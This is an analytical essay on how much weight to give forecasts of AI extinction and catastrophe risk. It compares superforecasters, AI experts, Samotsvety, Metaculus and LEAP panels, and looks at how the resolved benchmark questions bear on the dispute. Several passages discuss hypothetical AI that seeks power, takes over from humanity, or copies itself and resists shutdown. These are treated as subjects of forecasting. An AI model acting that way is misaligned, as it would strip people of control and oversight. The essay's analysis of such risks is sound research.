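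The superforecaster answered that people should look at the two projects together. FRI had not chosen the XPT's superforecasters for their views on AI, and months of discussion had not changed their minds either. Critics had blamed the conditions, so FRI improved them, and the skeptics still didn't change their minds. He thought the less skeptical superforecasters probably wouldn't have either, since the two groups' medians were not very far apart. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics partly agreed. This expert could imagine skeptics starting with low estimates and raising them by a few points as the discussion exposed holes in their early thinking, but this had not happened.

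The two projects together are stronger evidence than either alone, but nobody has yet given a broad group of superforecasters good conditions for learning about AI. The XPT had a broader group but poor conditions, and the collaboration gave good conditions to people who had already made up their minds. FRI left the less skeptical superforecasters out of the collaboration, and they might have been the easiest to persuade.

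The skeptics typically spent 80 hours making their case to careful people, several of whom had strong forecasting records, and they also apparently changed few minds. If the skeptics' resistance counts against the argument that AI is dangerous, the concerned participants' resistance should count against the skeptics' argument, though perhaps less heavily if the concerned participants had more to lose by changing their minds.

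Another commenter still suspected that the skeptics had not thought deeply enough, because their reasons seemed weak to him. Someone replied that the skeptics had spent 80 hours on the subject and that he simply disagreed with them. That reply is fair, because if the only evidence that people have not thought enough is that they reach a different conclusion, no amount of work could show that they have.

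### What would show that more hours matter

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger asked whether critics believe the two sides would have agreed after 1,000 hours, and said he saw no evidence for it. There is little evidence against it either, since participants spent only 25 to 100 hours on the project. The skeptics' median rose by a fifth in 80 hours, from 0.10% to 0.12%. That was probably chance, since five people raised their estimates and four lowered theirs. But even if the rise was real and continued at the same rate, the median would reach about 1% after 1,000 hours, a twentieth of the other side's 20%.

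A better test would begin with superforecasters chosen without regard to their opinions about AI. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to spend 100 hours studying AI with capable advocates of both views, and the other half to spend 100 hours on an unrelated subject. Everyone would give a private estimate of AI risk before and after. Both groups would see the same news, so a difference between them could be attributed to the study and discussion. If the first group's estimate rose from 0.4% to 2% and the second group's stayed the same, the critics would have been right that the XPT figure reflected too little engagement. If neither estimate changed, the critics would have to argue that even 100 hours with good teachers is too little.

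The test wouldn't need an enormous number of people. Suppose researchers want to detect a doubling of the typical estimate, and individual changes vary by a factor of about three. For an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each half would need about

$$16\left(\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 2}\right)^2 \approx 40$$

people. That makes 80 in all, slightly fewer than the superforecasters who answered the XPT's question about AI extinction. The cost would be high, at about 8,000 hours of skilled work, half of it on a subject that serves only as a comparison.

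FRI's ideas for future collaborations include a smaller group of participants who work well together, research teams to support them, and more time in person. These changes might produce more agreement, but without random assignment nobody could tell whether extra study had caused it.

Even a clear rise in the estimates would show only that studying AI makes superforecasters more worried. Studying could make them more accurate, or 100 hours of skilled advocacy could mislead them, much as one remark about aliens raised McCluskey's estimate 200-fold. Researchers could partly separate these possibilities by also asking both halves to forecast AI developments over the next year or two. If the half that studied AI became more worried and also predicted those developments better, an outsider would have a good reason to prefer their new estimate to the 0.38%.

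## Skilled forecasters who assign high probabilities

Some people with excellent forecasting records think AI is far more dangerous than the XPT's superforecasters did. Scott Alexander ran a forecasting contest for 2023 and named some forecasters whose results seemed to reflect skill rather than luck, including a team called Samotsvety, the forecasting website Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

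If people who forecast as well as superforecasters put the risk at 10% or more, then skill alone can't explain why superforecasters put it as low as 0.38%, and an outsider would need another reason to prefer the lower figure. The strength of this argument depends on how good the worried forecasters' records are and on what exactly they were forecasting.

### Samotsvety

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER and now called the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The platform compares forecasters with each other, and a negative score means someone did better than the others. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the three came first in 2020 with a score of -0.912, while the second-best team scored -0.062. In 2021 they scored -3.259, against -0.889 for the runner-up and -0.267 for the platform's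 "Pro Forecasters". Alexander called their winning margin "absolutely obscene", which Samotsvety quotes on its home page.

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Lifland asked the group to estimate the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100, in which AI systems with goals of their own take power from people. The estimates assumed that no earlier catastrophe prevented people from building such systems. Samotsvety (2022) reports the answers of eleven members, including Lifland, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of odds of the other nine, which was 25%.

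Most of these people had at least read a long report by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival, and the group discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. Almost everyone put the chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, though Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism.

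Only three of the eleven forecasters behind the 25% estimate won the contests, though. The others have good but less impressive records. Eight of the eleven list Brier scores on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, that are 21% to 37% lower than the median for other forecasters. Four of the eleven hold the title of superforecaster. Forecasters on such sites choose which questions to answer, which can inflate their scores. Lifland says his own advantage there is somewhat inflated because he sometimes chose questions after other forecasters told him the crowd seemed very wrong on them.

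### Lifland, Wildeford and Metaculus

Lifland himself estimated in 2022 that there was a 35% chance of AI takeover by 2100. He was still first on INFER's all-time ranking in February 2024, but his record on AI is much weaker than his overall record. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he reports coming 70th out of 146 in a contest about AI progress on the website Hypermind and 15th in another on Metaculus. Like the crowd, he had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests of mathematical skill and general knowledge.

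That experience made him expect powerful AI sooner and become somewhat more worried. He also wrote that he had no clear way to turn a surprising test result into a long-run forecast and was adjusting by intuition. His contest results therefore lend little support to the 35%, though other people's estimates have the same weakness.

Lifland apparently hasn't become much less worried since then. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development published in 2025 with two endings. In an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), the interviewer says that everyone dies in the ending the team considered more likely, and Lifland doesn't dispute it. He says the team added the other ending partly to avoid seeming more confident than it was. Calling one of two endings more likely is also much vaguer than giving a probability of extinction by 2100, so the interview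 doesn't replace the 2022 figure.

Wildeford's case provides less evidence, because the reader who named him didn't give his estimate and listed him only as a possible example of lasting skill. He also had a connection to the others, since Samotsvety published its AI forecasts partly because he had asked for them in a comment on one of Lifland's essays.

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus, which combines users' answers into a community prediction. In summer 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, the community put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 6%, using a definition close to the XPT's. That was nearly three times the XPT superforecasters' 2.13% and half the AI experts' 12%. By July 2023 the figure had risen to 15%, so Metaculus became an example of good forecasters putting the risk above 10%, but it was not one while the XPT was running.

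Lifland gives Metaculus little weight on AI, although its estimate is closer to his than the superforecasters' is. He argues that the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions, and he guesses that fewer than a fifth of those who forecast on AI have done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report would take. On ordinary questions the community is good but not exceptional. A commenter on *Samotsvety’s AI risk forecasts*, a post of the same results on an effective altruism forum, calculated that Lifland alone had been about as accurate as the whole community. More recently, *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* describes automated forecasters as close to the community in accuracy but still behind Metaculus's selected "Pros".

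The table lists these estimates alongside the superforecasters'. All the estimates in it are now more than three years old and should be read as historical.

| Forecasters | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Metaculus community | Summer 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 6% |
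| Metaculus community | July 2023 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 15% |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
| Lifland | 2022 | AI takeover by 2100 | 35% |

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

Good Judgment's study offers a better comparison because the company asked superforecasters about the same report that Samotsvety had discussed. The now-defunct FTX Future Fund proposed the study, and Open Philanthropy took it over with a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report separately in September 2022. They then discussed it on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts, and Good Judgment collected final answers in May 2023.

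Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true. The first is that by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation. The second is that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that it will be much harder to make systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to make ones that do but still look attractive to use. The fourth is that some of those will seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost control. The sixth is that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic cut in humanity's potential.

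The results appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise | Carlsmith's report | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
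| Power-seeking causes huge damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate, by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' final answers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith's about the technology, with probabilities for the first three premises that multiply to about 42%, compared with his 21%. They were far more optimistic about what would happen next, with a product of about 0.5% for the last three premises, compared with his 25%. People who thought recent AI progress was hype would be unlikely to have given such high answers to the first three. Most of these superforecasters seem to have expected that dangerous systems would appear but that people would stop them before the systems took control.

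The median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, but other people had joined by then, so the rise may not mean that discussion made them more worried. Over the same period, the product of the median probabilities for the premises fell from about 0.9% to 0.2%. One reviewer gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 0.4%, but gave an overall estimate of 15%. The survey included a warning that splitting an argument into many steps can push the result too low, and some reviewers may have allowed for this while others didn't.

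Good Judgment labelled ten of the original reviewers as AI experts. Their median overall estimate was 0.15%. The median for the other eleven was about 0.3%, which is approximate because a few gave answers such as "less than 1%" instead of an exact figure. The superforecasters with AI expertise were, if anything, slightly less worried. They were also more divided, since three of the ten gave 5% or more and another three gave less than one in ten million.

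Across both groups, 15 of the 21 forecasters put the risk below 1%, and five put it at 5% or above, including one at 12% and one at 15%. The remaining forecaster wrote "20% or around 0%". They had all earned the same title and reviewed the same report, and Good Judgment had recruited them as a panel without selecting for worry about AI. Their answers are probably better evidence than Samotsvety's that forecasting skill doesn't determine someone's view of AI risk, though most of them gave low estimates.

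Carlsmith, who worked for the organisation that paid for the study, had to decide how far to defer to a result he disagreed with. The result made him only a little less confident in his own view, because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he doubted that superforecasters' skill extended to such distant questions. He also regarded the last premise as largely a matter of philosophy. But he acknowledged that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. He added that good forecasters may be best at weighing considerations, a skill their written reasons might not show. The numbers may therefore deserve some weight even from an outsider who finds the reviews weak.

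### How much of the gap comes from the questions

Samotsvety's 25% is an estimate of AI takeover, not extinction, and a takeover could leave billions of people alive. But for 25% to be consistent with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, only about one in 66 takeovers could end in extinction. Someone could expect takeovers to be that survivable, but the two groups almost certainly disagreed about more than definitions.

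Two other forecasts are more directly comparable. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, while Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 6% for an existential catastrophe by 2200 from loss of control over AGI. Samotsvety's question had no deadline and covered other ways AI might cause a catastrophe, but Lifland says he mainly had takeovers in mind and guesses that several others did too. The two groups of skilled forecasters therefore differed by a factor of about six on nearly the same question.

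### Friends, favourites and short questions

The worried forecasters may have influenced one another. Samotsvety chose members mostly for their accuracy and sensible comments, but it found some through social connections, and Lifland says this tilted the group towards effective altruism. To check the effect, he calculated separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining Samotsvety. They put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 14%. They put the chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 at 23%, compared with 38% for the whole group.

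Both figures are lower than the full group's but still far above the superforecasters'. However, Lifland again dropped the highest and lowest answers, so each figure averages only three people's estimates. Those three had also discussed Carlsmith's report with the rest of the team. The five put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 77%, compared with 73% for the whole group, so their lower estimates came from expecting less harm rather than slower progress.

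Some of the same people also appear elsewhere in this debate. Yagudin co-wrote Arb's review of skilled forecasters and experts, and Molly Hickman, who later defended AI risk estimates against Narayanan and Kapoor, was among the eleven. This doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but an outsider who hears the same view from a forecasting team, a reviewer and a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor may be hearing it from one group of acquaintances.

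The reader who listed the worried forecasters warned that the sample was tiny and depended on whom Alexander had noticed. He added that he shared the forecasters' worries and might have been looking for support. His list had a fourth name, Ezra Karger, whose estimate of AI risk he didn't know. According to *Forecasting Research Institute*, a page in an archive of Alexander's blog, Karger outscored all but four of the 4,215 participants in one contest. If Karger's estimate were low, the list would be much less striking.

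A list of skilled forecasters who assign high probabilities is easy to assemble even when few forecasters do. Two of Good Judgment's 21 reviewers gave more than 10%. If the same share of the XPT's 88 superforecasters were that worried, there would be about eight of them, enough for an impressive list without any change in the median. Someone who thinks the risk is low could respond by listing the nine superforecasters among the skeptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration.

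It is also unclear whether the worried forecasters are as accurate as the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that even Metaculus's Pros are not superforecasters, because the term refers to a specific, team-based process and not just to being good at forecasting. The company sells that process, so it has an interest in the distinction. Still, Samotsvety won its contests on a different platform against different people, and a fair comparison would require both groups to answer the same questions at the same time.

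Even a fair comparison would probably rest on short-term questions. Two of Lifland's better INFER scores came from questions about whether Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 and whether the chip company Nvidia would buy its rival Arm by March of that year. Success on these is no better a guide to accuracy about 2100 than the superforecasters' record on elections. This limits the authority of the worried forecasters and the superforecasters equally, so it doesn't restore the idea that forecasting skill is evidence for a low estimate.

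These cases show that some good forecasters think AI is dangerous and some people who know about AI think it is fairly safe. Among the superforecasters with AI expertise, some gave almost zero and one gave 15%. A handful of examples can't show whether the best forecasters tend to be more or less worried than others, and the XPT found no link between short-run accuracy and risk estimates. To find out, someone would have to ask the same question about extinction to everyone above a fixed accuracy cutoff in a large contest, such as the 42 people in the top 1% of Alexander's 4,215 entrants. Until then, Samotsvety's example is a reason to be less sure that good forecasters would agree on 0.38%, but only a weak reason to adopt an estimate near 25%.

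## What the questions resolved so far show

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first 38 XPT questions with known answers, which covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The XPT had 172 questions in total, though that figure seems to count each date within a question separately.

Neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more accurate on the questions resolved so far. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants finished 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). On a bell curve, a forecaster who moves up from the middle by that much overtakes only about 7% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so luck could easily explain it. With only 38 questions, FRI could have missed a modest real difference, but a large one would probably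 have shown up.

Both groups did much better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, which would be at about the 3rd percentile of participants. This is good reason to prefer either group's short-run forecasts to a casual guess.

The participants did less well against two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept moving as before. The no-change rule would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction occurred, so its success on these questions doesn't support a low estimate of extinction risk.

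Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The gain over individuals is a reason to prefer a group's median to any one member's opinion, but it doesn't help an outsider choose between the superforecasters' median and the experts'.

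### Four surprises about AI

The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of AI models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. QuALITY, one of the three tests, tests how well a model understands long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
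|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

For the three tests, the percentages are presumably the chances forecasters gave of a score at least as high as the one AI models reached. A forecaster who neither overestimated nor underestimated the scores would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were well below that, and the superforecasters were lower still.

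*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the same mistake in an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the true results fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts. The XPT also included MATH, so the two results are not fully independent, but Steinhardt's makes it less likely that the XPT happened to recruit unusually cautious people.

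### From 65 to 1 down to 2.8 to 1

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how far the four results should move an outsider towards the experts. Suppose the outsider begins with even odds between two hypotheses, that the experts' picture of AI progress is right and that the superforecasters' is. Each result favours the experts by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

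$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

Odds of 65 to 1 mean 98.5% confidence in the experts' picture, which is a lot to get from four questions.

The results were almost certainly not independent. Better training methods tend to raise models' scores on many tests at once, and MATH and the Olympiad both test mathematics. If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply one chance in 500 that AI would do at least this well on all four, and the superforecasters' would imply about one in 32,000. Those odds are so low that it is more likely both groups made one mistake, about how fast AI was improving, than that they were unlucky four separate times.

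If there was only one surprise, the four results together should count about as much as one typical result. The geometric mean of their ratios, the fourth root of 65, is about 2.8, which raises the outsider's confidence in the experts' picture from 50% to 74%. Reading long texts and solving mathematical problems are different enough that the results may count as slightly more than one surprise. Counting them as two would give a ratio of about 8 to 1.

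Even with full independence, 65 to 1 is probably too high. The exact test scores are known, so Bayes' rule should use the probability of exactly those scores, but the table seems to give the probability of those scores or higher. If both groups' forecasts followed bell curves of the same width, the ratios for the three tests would fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and the product of all four ratios would fall to about 21.

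These calculations also leave out the possibility that neither group was right. A third forecaster who had given each of the four results a 60% chance would have done better than both. If the results were independent, they would favour this forecaster over the experts by about 65 to 1, the same ratio by which they favour the experts over the superforecasters. Anyone who treats the larger ratio as a reason to believe the experts should therefore give equal weight to the evidence that the experts' probabilities were too low.

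### Did the experts know more, or just expect more?

The dispute is about AI, so it is reasonable to look at the AI questions separately. But the questions on climate technology suggest another explanation for the experts' better results.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about two climate technologies, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

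In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts better for AI, which advanced quickly, and worse for green hydrogen and carbon capture, which didn't. The AI experts may have understood something about the technology that the superforecasters missed. But specialists may also tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on, and AI happened to advance quickly. Two climate questions, answered by a different set of experts, can't settle which explanation is right. If the second is even partly right, the 2.8 to 1 ratio overstates how much the AI experts understood.

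The superforecasters' caution helped them on climate technology and hurt them on AI, so whether their overall score equals the experts' depends on the mix of questions. If FRI had asked more questions about AI and fewer about slow-moving quantities, the experts might have scored higher.

### Why the odds don't carry over to extinction

An outsider could ignore all these doubts and weight the two estimates of extinction risk by the same odds. Odds of 2.8 to 1 in the experts' favour would raise the equal-weight average from 1.69% to about 2.3%, and odds of 65 to 1 to just under 3%. But the outsider would need a reason to think that people who predict test scores better also judge extinction risk better.

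The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks. It divided the participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The lack of correlation is only weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, because the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions on other topics, such as the price of hydrogen. The people who best understood AI may have been only average on the other questions. A ranking based on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but four closely related results are too few to rank individuals reliably. The lack of correlation is still a reason not to claim that the accurate forecasters were on one side.

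A second difficulty is that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed on most short-run indicators, as Karger and colleagues found. When both sides give an event the same probability, the result can't favour either side, however surprising it is.

FRI's original report on the tournament, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says there was "little or no separation" between superforecasters and experts on how AI would score on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030. That seems hard to reconcile with ratios of two or three on the scores already reached. The groups may have had similar central forecasts while the experts gave high scores more probability. Or both groups may have expected models to be near the top of the scale by 2030, leaving little room to disagree. Either way, two people could agree about how well AI will do on these tests and still differ tenfold on the probability that it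 will kill everyone.

### What if the superforecasters had expected AI sooner?

The experts' defenders can reply that the superforecasters' low estimate depended on their expectation of slow AI progress. If progress is faster than they expected, their estimate should rise, and the results on the AI questions would matter.

In FRI's survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, which can be roughly compared with their forecasts in the XPT. Astral Codex Ten uses 0.38%, the median of all the superforecasters in the XPT, which makes the survey figure look about 2.6 times as high. Hadshar uses 0.225%, the median XPT answer of the 78 superforecasters who took the survey, so the survey figure was really about 4.4 times as high.

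Expecting AI too late could therefore have made the superforecasters' estimate perhaps four times lower than their own reasoning implies, but it can't explain most of their disagreement with the experts, whose estimate was still six times as high under the same assumption.

The groups were closer on a different assumption covered in the survey, that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2070. The survey defined this as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak.

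| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

In the XPT, experts thought economic growth this fast was about ten times as likely as superforecasters did. When both groups assumed it would happen, their estimates of extinction risk differed by only a factor of three for 2100 and by less than a factor of two for 2200. This suggests that they disagreed partly about whether AI would transform the economy. Growth this fast would therefore be better evidence about the dispute than another high test score, because superforecasters considered it so unlikely.

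These conditional answers are all rough, since only 23 experts gave them and they cover extinction from any cause. They also don't fit well with the rest of the data. Superforecasters had a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, so they presumably gave at least an even chance to something like AGI by 2070. If the risk with AGI was 1%, their overall estimate should have been at least 0.5%, more than twice the 0.225% they gave. The experts' answers have the same problem, since half of 6% is 3% and they had said 2%. Medians of different questions needn't multiply exactly, and the definitions were not identical. But many participants may not have based their first estimate of extinction risk on a date for AGI, in which case they couldn't work out from a corrected date how much to change that estimate.

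### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, FRI has run a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, and members of the public answer many of the same questions. LEAP's experts are a broader group than the XPT's AI experts, so differences between the two surveys' results may come from who answered as well as from what they learned in between.

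The superforecasters no longer expect powerful AI later than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. For the experts, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%.

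The definition required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The XPT used a different definition, and its medians for advanced AI were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. The order of the two groups has since reversed, but because the definitions differ, the thirteen years between the superforecasters' medians of 2060 and 2047 are not a precise measure of how far they have moved.

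A better measure is a LEAP question that the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered twice, nine months apart. FRI asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap. This is some evidence against the charge that superforecasters ignore developments in AI. It also suggests that the experts started closer to the view both groups now hold, though nobody yet knows whether that view is right.

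Short-run forecasts are nearly identical too. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest software task, in hours of work by a human expert, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. For the end of the year, experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both groups may well turn out too low again, but their forecasts are only six minutes apart, so the result can't show which group to trust. They differ more on when the figure will reach eight hours. The median superforecaster says 2028 and the median expert 2030, so this time very fast progress would favour the superforecasters.

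In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute takes this as a sign that the median expert is still "substantially underestimating" progress. According to a note beneath the article, the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. The improvement was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, though the forecast was still off by about five years.

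If experts are now underestimating AI progress too, the AI results of 2025 are a weaker reason to defer to them, because both groups underestimated that progress and the experts were only closer. An outsider might do better to expect faster progress than either group's median forecast, rather than switch from one group to the other.

### What LEAP adds on risk

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, experts surveyed by LEAP estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates and defines "catastrophe" almost exactly as the XPT did. The experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

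| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The XPT's AI experts put this risk at 12% by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The broader panel's estimate is lower than that even when it assumes rapid progress. If progress is slow, the panel's estimate is 2%, almost the same as the 2.13% that the XPT's superforecasters gave in 2022. So part of the XPT's gap between experts and superforecasters probably came from whom FRI had recruited as experts. The same panelists' estimates for 2100 also differed fivefold between scenarios, nearly as much as the two XPT groups differed on this question.

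FRI's summary gives these medians for experts only, but it compares the groups on a much smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm, but an accident in a power grid could meet this threshold, so someone could expect several such accidents while giving extinction a chance of well under 1%. FRI devoted the next survey, in August 2026, to AI's benefits, so these seem to be its latest figures on the risks.

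The meaning of a LEAP forecast depends on exactly what the panel was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. An expert could have answered 23% while thinking rapid progress very unlikely, if they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and everyone else would disagree. FRI corrected the text after a reader complained. The later question about AGI also depends on the panel's future opinion, but its 80% is the estimated probability that a majority will agree.

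### Superforecasters on their own replacement

Superforecasters have also predicted when AI would match them at forecasting. FRI's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with people on questions about the near future. In a LEAP survey FRI published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to FRI's description of superforecasters as "bullish" and says the full report is more nuanced than the summary.

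By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that the best AI systems probably matched superforecasters. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table, which covers only questions that the institute draws from datasets. If the final results agree, AI will have improved at forecasting, the one field where superforecasters are the experts, faster than they expected. But like the superforecasters, an AI system that matches them on such questions has no record of forecasting events eighty years away.

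FRI will be able to score many more of the XPT's own questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

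## Questions chosen in advance to settle the dispute

FRI staff chose the XPT's short-run questions, and people who disagreed about extinction often gave similar answers to them. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, FRI asked the 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants to help find better ones. It wanted questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 as much as possible.

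Suppose two people agree that an AI able to copy itself and resist shutdown would be very dangerous, but only one of them expects such an AI by 2030. Learning in 2030 who was right should bring their estimates of extinction risk closer together. If both expect AI to pass a law exam, or neither thinks the exam matters to the risk, the result won't help.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. FRI turned the most promising into 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. They estimated the chance that each event would happen and the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. FRI then calculated what their estimate of that risk should be if the event didn't happen.

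### How much one person expects to learn

FRI gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average out to the original one:

$$0.2\times 6.2\%+0.8\times 29.7\%=25\%$$

This has to be true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent. Someone who expected their estimate to average 30% after hearing the answer would already have a reason to say 30%. The participant in the example can still give a rise an 80% chance, because the less likely fall would be four times as large and so balances it.

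One skeptic noticed that their forecast broke this rule. They thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards, and realised the estimate must be too low. They raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, from one in 100 million to one in a million.

Since the average change is always zero, FRI measures the size of the possible changes instead. Its "value of information" compares each possible new estimate with the old one on a logarithmic scale, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Call the current estimate $u$, the chance of the crux $c$, and the new estimates $u_1$ if it happens and $u_0$ if it doesn't. Then

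$$\text{VOI}=c\,D(u_1,u)+(1-c)\,D(u_0,u)$$

where

$$D(q,p)=q\log_{10}\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

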